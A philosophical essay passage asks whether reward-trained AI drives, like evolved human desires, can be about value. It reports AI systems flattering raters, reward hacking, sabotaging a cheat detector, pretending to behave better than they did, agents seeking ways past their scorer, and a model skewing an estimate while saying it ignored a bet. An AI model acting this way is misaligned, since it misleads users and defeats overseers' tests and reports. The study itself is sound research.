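6. So if value realism is true, our desires are probably a poor guide to what is good.

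Street compares relying on such desires to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. But she finds it far-fetched to conclude that desires are a poor guide to value, so she rejects realism instead.

Street's evidence for step 1 is that people's values are roughly what we would expect if selection had influenced them. Across cultures, people tend to think that they should protect their lives, do more for their own children than for strangers, and return kindness. They could instead have thought that a person's kindness is a reason to harm that person. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have helped them. Street admits that the details are speculative, and says her argument shows what would follow if they are roughly right.

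She doubts that people inherit full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". She thinks selection acted directly on simpler tendencies to feel that something is called for, such as the pull a bird might feel towards feeding its young, and that these tendencies then influenced people's judgements. This makes the argument especially threatening to Oddie's view, because these felt pulls closely resemble the desires he treats as data about value.

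According to Street, reasoning doesn't correct for evolution's influence on people's values, because people can test their values only against other values they hold, and selection has influenced those too. This is a reason to take seriously the earlier worry that the hiker's desires might all be wrong in the same direction.

### Did selection favour true views about value?

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Street defends by comparing two explanations. On the *tracking account*, our ancestors did better because they recognised truths about value. On the *adaptive link account*, they did better simply because their attitudes connected circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

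She thinks the adaptive link account is simpler, clearer and more informative. It is simpler because it doesn't mention independent values, the same advantage the original story about disgust had over Johnston's alternative. It is clearer because we can see why an animal should notice a fire. It is harder to see why an animal should notice truths about independent values, since no creature can "run into such truths or fall over them or be eaten by them". Some truths are not worth detecting. For example, most animals would only waste energy by sensing the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves.

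The adaptive link account is more informative because it also explains our mistakes. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That tendency could have spread because it directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it. If outsiders don't deserve worse treatment, the tendency can't be explained by saying that they do.

Artiga objects that Street can't count values as an extra assumption, because her argument assumes realism in order to show where it leads. This is partly right, but the claim that values influenced evolution is still an additional one, just as someone who already believes in ghosts makes a further claim if she says that they turn the windmill. Artiga's other objection is better. If we doubt that our beliefs could track angels because angels may have no effects, we add nothing to the doubt that angels have effects. Similarly, if Street's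 argument depends on values having no effects, realists already had that problem. Whether the debunking argument works against Oddie's view therefore depends largely on whether his case for values as causes succeeds.

Realists who identify goodness with a natural property have an easier answer. If being good is, for example, meeting needs, our ancestors could have detected it much as they detected cliffs. Street asks how we know which natural property goodness is. To find out, we have to start from judgements such as "Hitler was morally depraved", and natural selection has influenced our judgements too. She adds that knowing *which* natural property is goodness could hardly have helped anyone to reproduce.

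A tracking theorist might answer that goodness is whatever our desires have the function of tracking. Our desires could then hardly be wrong on the whole, but the view would no longer be realist. Street describes male lions, which often kill cubs that are not their own, and asks what we would value if we had evolved to be more like them. On the tracking theorist's answer, such creatures would track something else and call it "good", and neither they nor we would be mistaken. A realist wants to say that if killing the cubs seems good to them, they are wrong about the same thing that we are right about. So something other than tracking has to make both their desires and ours about goodness.

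The debunking argument therefore has different results on the two theories of content. Street presents the danger for realists as widespread error. If selection had nothing to do with value, the hiker's desire could be in error on a phenomenal theory, because it would still be about goodness. On a tracking theory, her desire wouldn't be about value at all, so it couldn't be mistaken about value, though it might be perfectly accurate about need.

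Some realists suggest that we recognise value through an ability that evolved for other reasons, just as people can do astrophysics although nobody thinks that selection favoured it. Street replies that recognising independent values would take a specialised ability, and that such an ability is no more likely than the human eye to be an accidental by-product. If the ability grew out of a simpler one that already detected value, the realist has to explain how the simpler one arose. The by-product suggestion is especially unpromising for felt desires, which seem to be old and widespread among animals.

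Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of Street's dilemma is harmless to realists if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side is harmless if the claim is false. He concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. One half of such an argument might start by supposing that relief from pain is good. Selection made animals averse to pain because pain usually accompanies damage to the body. Animals would then want relief, which is good, although its goodness did not cause them to want it.

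This may seem to assume the answer, since Street would ask how we know that relief is good. She also argues that pain is bad only because of our attitudes to it. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation that had been hurting him, it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. However, even if the injured man's pain is bad only because he is averse to it, its badness need not depend on the hiker's attitudes, so her desire to help could still match something independent of her. But a match that selection produced in this way would not give her desire the function of detecting goodness. It might therefore help a realist defend her beliefs about value, but it doesn't help Milona explain what her desire is about.

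### From content to acquaintance

Even if desires have the function of detecting value, it doesn't follow that they acquaint anyone with it. The firing of a cockroach's neurons may be about predators without making the cockroach aware of anything. Tyler Burge, whom Milona quotes, thinks that creatures such as clams and worms have senses with the function of responding to their surroundings but don't perceive those surroundings. The acquaintance thesis requires conscious awareness, and showing that desires have a function isn't enough to establish that.

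A desire's content also doesn't settle whether the desire is an awareness of value or an error. The hiker's desire to help the injured man and her desire to help the actor came from the same dispositions, so a tracking theory gives them the same kind of content. A defender of acquaintance needs a further difference between them. Helping the injured man really would be good, and that goodness must also make the desire what it is on this occasion. Inherited dispositions alone can't guarantee that it does.

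Johnston calls the contact he has in mind a "sensory encounter with value". Sight suggests how such an encounter might be possible. People see a table directly even though light from it has to reach them first, and the man's grimace might similarly let the hiker be directly aware of the goodness of helping. But the hiker notices the grimace and wants to help *because* of it, whereas someone who sees a table does not usually notice the pattern of light on her retina. That makes the hiker more like someone who sees smoke and realises that there is a fire. Johnston can answer that a listener hears the ravishing quality in a cellist's tone rather than inferring it from the sound. To apply this to the hiker, he has to show that when she looks at the man with feeling, she is aware of something in his situation that the walker who went past could not have worked out from the same facts.

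## What reward training puts into a system

Natural selection influenced people's desires over millions of years. Engineers can give an AI system new tendencies much faster by letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. They call the score its **reward**. A **reward-shaped drive** is a stable tendency, acquired through such training, to pursue some outcome. We need to know what the training changes, and whether the result is a desire, before asking whether such a drive could be about anything good.

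### From a number to a tendency

The simplest training rule keeps an estimate of how much reward each kind of action brings. After each attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that the action actually brought:

*new estimate = old estimate + rate × (reward − old estimate)*

The part in brackets is the error in the estimate. The rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error a single attempt corrects.

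Suppose a chatbot can answer people's questions about their own work either flatteringly or accurately. Human raters approve 90% of its flattering answers and 70% of its accurate ones. An answer they approve earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. Both estimates start at 0.5, and the rate is 0.1. If the raters approve the first flattering answer, the estimate for flattery rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If they reject the next one, it falls to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55) = 0.495. The estimates go up and down like this in any single run, but on average they change as follows:

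| Answers of each kind so far | Estimate for flattery | Estimate for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If the chatbot then always gives the kind of answer with the higher estimate, it will flatter everyone. A difference of 20 percentage points in the raters' approval is enough to cause this, even though they never asked for flattery and approve most accurate answers. Nothing in the rule is about truth or flattery, and it would have produced an accurate chatbot if the two approval rates had been reversed.

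A real chatbot runs on a *language model* rather than a short list of estimates. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Reward training changes these numbers so that answers that receive more reward than average become more probable. Suppose raters approve 90% of flattering answers and 70% of accurate ones. If the chatbot flatters half the time, its average approval rate is 80%. Flattering answers are 10 points above that average and accurate ones 10 points below, so training makes flattery more common. By the time the chatbot flatters in 90% of its answers, the average has risen to 88%, and accurate answers are 18 points below it.

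People can't rate millions of answers, so engineers often use a *reward model*, a second program that predicts the raters' judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and engineers adjust the model until the differences in score fit the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If raters choose a flattering answer over another answer three times out of four, the flattering one should score about 1.1 higher. The chatbot then trains on these scores instead of the raters' judgements.

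A reward model also copies the raters' inconsistencies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, examines three pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. People rated the harmfulness of a request differently depending on its wording, which suggests that they were forming a judgement on the spot rather than reporting one they already had.

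The example's assumption that people like flattery has some support. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who were deciding how much to donate to charity judged a language model's advice to be more sycophantic than a human's, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and still preferred it. The models also shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often, so sycophancy may not be why participants preferred their advice.

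### Trained on reward, but for what?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't simply conclude that the chatbot wants reward and flatters people to get it. He imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes that led the robot to do this, which were presumably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that if it pressed the button, its future behaviour would change. But it has no tendency to do things for the sake of button presses, because there was no such tendency for the training to strengthen. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might make the robot care about buttons instead.

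Turner rejects the objection that, because training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, it must select systems that aim at reward. By the same reasoning, he says, people would aim above all at leaving descendants, and they don't. He adds that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, then training favours reaching red things just as much as earning reward.

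This shows that a system trained on reward need not want reward, but it doesn't show that such a system is unlikely to want it. Turner says he had not analysed systems that start out as language models, which are harder for his argument. His robot knows nothing about reward when its training begins, but a language model has already learned from human writing about reward and about machines that seek it. If the model reasons during training about how to get a high score, and this reasoning leads to answers that score well, the training will strengthen the reasoning too.

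Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration that a system's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for. They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other.

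The same researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Again, following either colour or shape would have led to the reward in training, so the network's tendency to follow colour must have come from something about the network or the way it learned.

Later work confirmed the result and found its limits. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained network got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the network may have done slightly better only because it avoided lava and monsters. But the problem was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network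 trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. Both remedies depend on knowing which two things the training has failed to separate, which is harder to know for a chatbot than for a game with one coin.

The network in CoinRun learned a simpler goal than its designers intended, but a language model may learn something much broader than the behaviour that earned the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success without solving the problem. They then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests, reason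 about harmful goals and pretend to be better behaved than it was. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time, although training had never rewarded sabotage.

When the training instructions allowed cheating, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so this is stronger evidence than the coin example that reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue. The explanation may be that, in human writing, other kinds of bad behaviour are associated with cheating against instructions but not with cheating that is permitted.

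In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a July attack on the company Hugging Face had mostly been looking for ways to get past the program that scored them (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they may have had a habit of passing tests by any available means.

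### When is a tendency a desire?

On the *dispositional* view, which matches Heathwood's behavioural sense of "want", to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. The chatbot then wants to flatter people. But a thermostat is disposed to keep a room at 20 degrees, and few people think it wants to. A defender of the view can add that a system wants an outcome only if it finds another way to reach it when the first is blocked. The network in CoinRun may not meet that standard. One picture in the 2023 paper shows it jumping against the wall at the end of a level, with the coin visible behind it. Perhaps it had a tendency to go right but no goal.

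Timothy Schroeder, in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, thinks that desire consists in a certain role in learning. On his view, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, so that representing it as having happened strengthens the tendencies that led up to it. A mother wants her son to be well if the thought that he is well has this effect on her. Acting and feeling pleasure are what desires usually cause, not what they are. (Timothy Schroeder is not the Mark Schroeder who asked how desire gets to be about value.)

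The dispositional view and Schroeder's view have different implications for the chatbot. During training, the raters' approval works as the reward, and flattery is only one of the tendencies it strengthens. So on Schroeder's view, if the chatbot desires anything, it desires approval, and its flattery is a habit. But it is not clear that the chatbot itself treats anything as a reward. A person's reward system is part of her brain, whereas the reward model is a separate program and the engineers' equipment makes the adjustments, so perhaps only the chatbot and the equipment together have the desire.

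On Schroeder's view, the released chatbot would also have no desires once its training ended, which is odd because it flatters people exactly as it did before. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning from feedback while they act, but a system whose training has stopped only acts. Schroeder could reply that a desire is a standing capacity, which people keep even when they are learning nothing. But a person who is learning nothing still has everything she needs to learn from a reward, and the released chatbot doesn't, unless somebody reconnects it to the training equipment.

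In *supervised learning*, engineers give a system examples of the correct output for each input, and it learns to match them. Systems trained this way and systems trained by reward both come to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only the systems trained by reward are agents, because reward training is sensitive to what an output leads to. The network in CoinRun, for example, jumps when it does because jumping at such moments has later led to reward.

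On this account, the flattering chatbot is barely an agent. It gives one answer and receives one score, and its answer doesn't affect what it faces next. A system rewarded for finishing a long programming task, where each step changes the situation it faces at the next, is much more plausibly an agent. A system that also used a model of its surroundings to compare possible actions in advance would come closer still to acting for reasons. It is more natural to say that a system wants things if it is an agent, but we can't tell from its agency what it wants, and the reward may fit several goals equally well.

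*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to what ChatGPT wants. Suppose the chatbot praises weak essays but corrects anyone about to take a dangerous dose of medicine. "It wants to flatter people" explains the praise but not the corrections. "It wants to help people, and overestimates how much praise helps" explains both. An interpretationist would accept the second explanation unless further behaviour counted against it, whatever reward had produced the behaviour.

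Interpretationism doesn't require the chatbot to be conscious, so it makes it fairly easy for a machine to have desires. But a desire explains behaviour well only if the behaviour is coherent across many situations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find a good case that language models have internal representations, but think the evidence about stable dispositions to act is inconclusive.

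None of these views requires a desire to be felt, so a chatbot could meet all their conditions and still have only a bare urge, which may be all a rat has when it "wants" something.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowed it to answer only "A" or "B", and swapped the order of the options to offset any tendency to choose the first.

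They then looked for a set of numbers, or *utilities*, that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility and some random variation around it. The probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on how large the gap between their averages is relative to the variation. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time, and if the gap is one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, it should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

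Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. In the largest models, preferences among three sampled outcomes ran in a circle, as the hiker's once did, less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

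Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, with and without a neutral option. The model favoured some countries over others when it had to choose, but answered "No preference" for every pair when it could. In other tests, on five models, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

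The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o had no preference. A person might say that she values everyone equally and still show a slight bias when she has to choose quickly, and training may simply have made GPT-4o say the acceptable thing when it could. But the neutral answers count against calling the ranking a deep bias, since we have no obvious reason to believe the forced answers rather than the free ones. The wider finding mostly stands, because random answers would not have formed such a consistent order.

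Consistent answers might still have no influence on anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out each model's utilities, which predicted about 94% of further choices correctly. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

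| What differed between the prompts | How often the first kind won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, which shouldn't have happened if the models were ignoring the promised outcomes because the competition's sponsor was made up. The models seem mostly to have followed the prompt and avoided helping with obviously bad causes. Their own rankings made no further difference. If a man said he cared far more about saving children than saving beetles, but worked no harder when children's lives depended on it, we would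 doubt that he had told us what he wanted.

Other experiments do find some influence. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model began at 54 million and revised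 its estimate down to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. In a small exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Changing a guess about giraffes takes no extra work, and the good outcome follows directly from the answer, whereas a better essay only makes a distant outcome more likely. So a model's preferences may influence what it says when the answer is uncertain without making it try much harder. The small test of effort is evidence against this, but Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue the same values in every setting. Another reason for caution is that, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models cared more about a partner's winnings and about the environment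 when they answered standard questions than when they played strategic games. On the dispositional view, models therefore have many desires that each hold in a narrow range of situations. An interpretationist has weaker grounds for attributing desires to them, since no single set of desires yet explains the questionnaires, the games and the essays together.

Even a stable preference may not come from reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest this is because they learned from much of the same text before reward training. If so, a model may rank outcomes as it does because of what people have written about them. To find out whether reward produced a preference, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reward training, or train copies of it on different rewards. This would be easy with the imaginary chatbot. A copy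 whose raters approved 90% of accurate answers and 70% of flattering ones would stop flattering people, and we would know its drive to flatter had come from the reward.

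## Could a reward-shaped drive carry normative content?

Suppose engineers train a chatbot on human approval and it acquires a stable tendency to help people solve their problems. This drive could have **normative content**, or content about what is good or should be done, in any of three senses. It might carry *information* about what is good. It might *represent* its object as good, so that it is mistaken if the object isn't. Or it might be *awareness* of value, with the authority that Johnston claims for felt desire.

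A thermometer under a baby's arm carries information about what is good for the baby, since a normal reading usually goes with a healthy child. But it represents only temperature, so a normal reading is still correct if the baby is seriously ill without a fever.

A learned taste for sweetness is different. Suppose a girl comes to like a sweet drink because it has given her energy when she was tired. Her liking plausibly represents the drink as good for her, because it can be wrong about that. If someone secretly replaces the sugar with saccharin, the drink will still taste good to her but will no longer give her energy. Her liking then can't be awareness of the drink's value as a source of energy, because the drink no longer has that value.

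### What a drive inherits from the raters

One thing carries information about another as long as the two vary together. Suppose half of the chatbot's possible answers would help the person asking, and raters approve 80% of the helpful answers and 40% of the unhelpful ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 40 helpful and 20 unhelpful, so an approved answer is helpful two times out of three. If helping people is good, a drive that training has fitted to the raters' approval will carry some information about what is good.

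A reward-shaped drive can carry normative content even when it favors the wrong things. In the earlier example, raters approved 90% of flattering answers and 70% of accurate ones. If the two kinds are equally common, only about 44% of approved answers are accurate, so approval is weak evidence against accuracy. Someone who knows about this bias can still learn from approval, just as someone who knows that a watch is always an hour slow can still use it to tell the time.

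Approval presumably varies with the good because raters appreciate some of what is good. A rater who has seen people in pain will prefer an answer that explains how to splint a leg to one that makes fun of the injury. The chatbot then learns to prefer it too, although it has never come across a broken leg. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) compares what language models learn from text with what people learn from each other. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are about uranium because they heard of it from others, who may also have heard of it from others. A language model joins the same kind of chain when it learns from text.

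A rating gives the chatbot less information than testimony gives a listener. Someone who testifies makes a claim that the listener can question, whereas a rater only picks one of two answers. Her choice doesn't show whether she picked the answer because it was kind, correct or short. Before reward training, however, a language model learns from text that contains explicit claims about what is good, along with many claims that contradict them.

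Ratings may still improve on one person's desires in a way that matters to Oddie. Raters with no connection to the person in a conversation resemble the nurse who knew neither child, so their preferences don't need the same correction for position. People who rate answers about their own essays do have a connection, which may be why they like flattery.

None of this acquaints the chatbot with value, just as a letter about Russell's table does not acquaint its reader with the table's shade. Even if every rater were acquainted with the goodness of relieving pain, the chatbot would receive at most the result of their acquaintance.

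### The good, the approved and the rewarded

A drive can represent something as good only if it can also be wrong. On the tracking theory, a state can be wrong because it has a function, usually one given by natural selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also provide functions. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from the *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so. A model that has learned only to predict text fails only when it predicts the wrong text. But when raters rank answers partly for truthfulness, success depends on the world. The model then acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a misrepresentation.

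They do not claim that such a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the connection with the world achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that this connection makes error possible. A prey animal's alarm reaction can be about predators, and so can be false, even if the animal has no understanding of death.

A more serious worry is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all accept a popular myth, they will reward the chatbot for repeating it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that something can have a function without performing it well. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

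This is a good reply about truth, since the facts explain many of the raters' choices. A rater approves the right date for a battle because she has looked it up. Extending the reply to goodness would require that the goodness of some answers explains why raters approved them. That again relies on the disputed claim that values have effects, which Milona needs for human desires.

Even if we grant that claim, training might have given the drive some other function. Suppose a man asks the chatbot about a business plan that will ruin him. The table gives four possible answers, including one that the reward model misjudges.

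| Answer | Good for the man? | Do raters approve? | Does the reward model score it highly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful, accurate criticism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blunt, accurate criticism | Yes | No | No |
| Flattery | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long answer with little in it | No | No | Yes |

A drive's function depends on the particular feature of answers that earned the reward in training. A drive to flatter is therefore about what pleases people, and a drive to help is about what solves their problems. Neither drive has the function of detecting reward, even though training strengthens every answer that the reward model scores highly, whatever its other features. Reward is the general standard that determines what persists in training, as leaving descendants is in natural selection. The pancreas was shaped by natural selection, but its function is to produce hormones, not to leave descendants.

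Solving someone's problem is a natural fact, so the chatbot's drive raises the same difficulty as the hiker's desire, which might have been about need rather than value. A realist who identifies such natural facts with value can say that both the desire and the drive are about value. Someone who rejects this identity has no more reason, on the tracking theory, to think that the hiker's desire is about value than to think that the chatbot's drive is.

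Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones argue in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that anyone who says emotions represent value must show that this relation is needed to explain something. We can apparently explain what the chatbot does by citing the ratings and the features of the answers, without mentioning goodness.

Often we can't tell whether a drive is about helping or about approval, since the two usually go together. Vision responds to light only as a means of detecting objects. The chatbot might likewise respond to signs of approval as a means of helping people, or it might help them as a means of getting approval. To find out, we need cases where helping someone wouldn't win their approval. If the chatbot praises the ruinous plan even when the man has said that he will invest his savings tomorrow, its drive is probably about approval. Including such cases in training might change what the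 drive is about as well as how the chatbot behaves, much as putting the coin in random places did for the network in CoinRun.

### What learning signals represent

Some philosophers have asked what the signals inside a learning system are about. Many animals seem to learn by a rule slightly more complicated than the one in the previous section, because it also counts what a situation leads to:

*error = (reward + value of what comes next) − value expected*

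In lecture slides, de Font Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. At first the sound has a value of 0. If the cheese brings a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, the error is (1 + 0) − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the error is (1 + 0) − 1 = 0, because the mouse expected the cheese. If the mouse hears the sound but the cheese doesn't arrive, the error is (0 + 0) − 1 = −1. The activity of dopamine neurons follows this error fairly closely.

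Shea (2012) holds that these signals represent other representations, as his title, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, states. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* says that, on his account, the signal indicates that an estimate of expected reward is inaccurate. An error of −1 would indicate that the mouse's estimate was 1 too high. The signal can be mistaken, so it passes the test for representation that the thermometer failed. But the signal is about an estimate of reward, and neither the signal nor the estimate is about whether cheese is good for the mouse.

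So on Shea's account learning signals have content, but that content is normative only if reward itself stands for something good. De Font Reaulx contrasts two views of what reward corresponds to. On the nativist view, it consists of signals from a few innate sources, such as food, sex and harm. On the goal-based view, it consists in achieving goals a person has acquired, such as truth, fairness or the well-being of her children. If the goal-based view is right, a person who comes to care about fairness will learn from fairness itself. The imaginary chatbot is closer to the nativist view, except that engineers rather than evolution determine what it finds rewarding. Even if it came to care about accuracy, its reward would still depend on approval.

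Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends a more ambitious claim, that felt pleasantness and unpleasantness represent value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings result from appraisals that are sensitive to what helped or harmed our ancestors, and to whatever learning has connected with those things.
2. The feelings therefore carry information about *adaptive value*, meaning how far something tends to promote survival and reproduction.
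3. They guide decisions and learning as they do because they carry this information.
4. On leading theories of content, a state represents what it carries information about if carrying that information explains its role.
5. So these feelings represent adaptive value.

The argument also covers learned feelings. In one example, someone eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus had caused the illness, her disgust would misrepresent the chicken. Reward training can go wrong in a similar way, by reinforcing a feature of an answer that merely accompanied what the raters liked.

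The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a state inside the chatbot varies with how well an answer will score, and training has given this state control over what the chatbot writes for that reason. By step 4, the state represents expected reward. But neither expected reward nor adaptive value is the same as goodness. Carruthers denies that pleasantness represents goodness as such. He compares it to an animal's impression that one group contains more things than another, which doesn't require a concept of number. A realist who wants human pleasure to represent more than adaptive value will need a further argument, and would need one for the chatbot too.

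Carruthers lists signs of liking or admiration from other people among the things humans find rewarding by nature, along with food, drink and orgasm. A chatbot that has learned only from approval is therefore a little like a person whose only natural source of pleasure is other people's approval.

*Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina 2020) defends the imperativist alternative, on which a pleasant experience commands the subject to get more of that very experience. The chatbot's drive also seems quite like a command, because training makes some outputs more probable. If it is only a command, it can be harmful or pointless but it can't be false. Carruthers replies that if a state has kept its role because it carries information, it describes something whether or not it also commands. This reply applies to both pleasant experiences and the chatbot's drive. So it is reasonable to think that some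 reward-shaped drives represent something, but it is less clear that they represent it as good.

### Training compared with natural selection

Street argued that natural selection would have given people the same desires whatever was good. Someone could argue similarly about training:

1. Training has largely determined what the chatbot pursues.
2. It favoured whatever the raters approved.
3. Given the same approvals, it would have favoured the same drives whatever was good.
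4. So the drives match what is good only by luck, unless the raters' approval depends on what is good.

The final condition has no obvious counterpart in natural selection. Infections and famines killed some of our ancestors and spared others without anyone judging what was worth wanting, whereas raters do make such judgements. If raters can recognise what is good, then it is no accident when a drive shaped by their ratings matches the good. But if Street's argument succeeds against the raters, it also applies to the chatbot, because their approval would match the good only by luck.

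Using more raters helps only a little with this problem. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. A shared evolutionary history would be likely to give them the same mistakes.

Good learning doesn't remove the problem either. Peter Railton has argued that people's moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts this but denies that it entitles philosophers to rely on their intuitions without further reasons to trust them. Similarly, the fact that a drive was learned well isn't by itself a reason to trust it, because a system that learns perfectly from raters who reward flattery will learn to flatter them.

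Whether a trainer aims at the good doesn't seem to determine whether the trained system represents anything as good. Two companies could train identical chatbots on identical ratings, one because it wants to help its users and the other because it wants them to keep coming back. If nothing else differed, the chatbots would behave identically, and it would be odd if only one of them represented helping as good. We do say that a smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke because its makers wanted it to. But people also make dowsing rods to find water, and that doesn't make the twitching of a rod a perception of water. A maker's intention may settle how other people should interpret a device without giving the device any content of its own.

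The aim matters more if it leads the trainer to correct mistakes. Suppose both companies discover that their chatbots flatter people. The first hires raters to check the facts and retrains its chatbot, while the second is pleased and changes nothing. The chatbots now have different histories, and accuracy explains more about what the first chatbot does. If the first company can recognise what is good, step 3 is no longer true of its chatbot, since the company would have changed the approvals if they had favoured something bad.

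Unlike natural selection, parents can correct themselves in this way. A child who enjoys teasing her brother may stop enjoying it because her parents keep asking her how he feels. So people's desires also come partly from training by others who were aiming at the good. Street would give the same reply, that evolution influenced the parents too. A trainer who aims at the good can make the chatbot's drives about as trustworthy as her own considered desires, but she can't show that her own desires are accurate by training it.

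### Does awareness of value have to be felt?

A drive could carry information about value, and even represent its object as good, without being awareness of value. Johnston's account of such awareness gives a short argument against crediting current AI systems with it:

1. To be aware of a thing's value, in Johnston's sense, is to feel attracted to it in a way that makes its appeal present.
2. Nothing is present in this way to a system that feels nothing.
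3. Nobody has shown that any AI system feels anything.
4. So nobody has shown that a reward-shaped drive is awareness of value.

The conclusion is only about what people have shown. A feeling of attraction would not be enough anyway, since the hiker had the same feeling when she wanted to help the actor.

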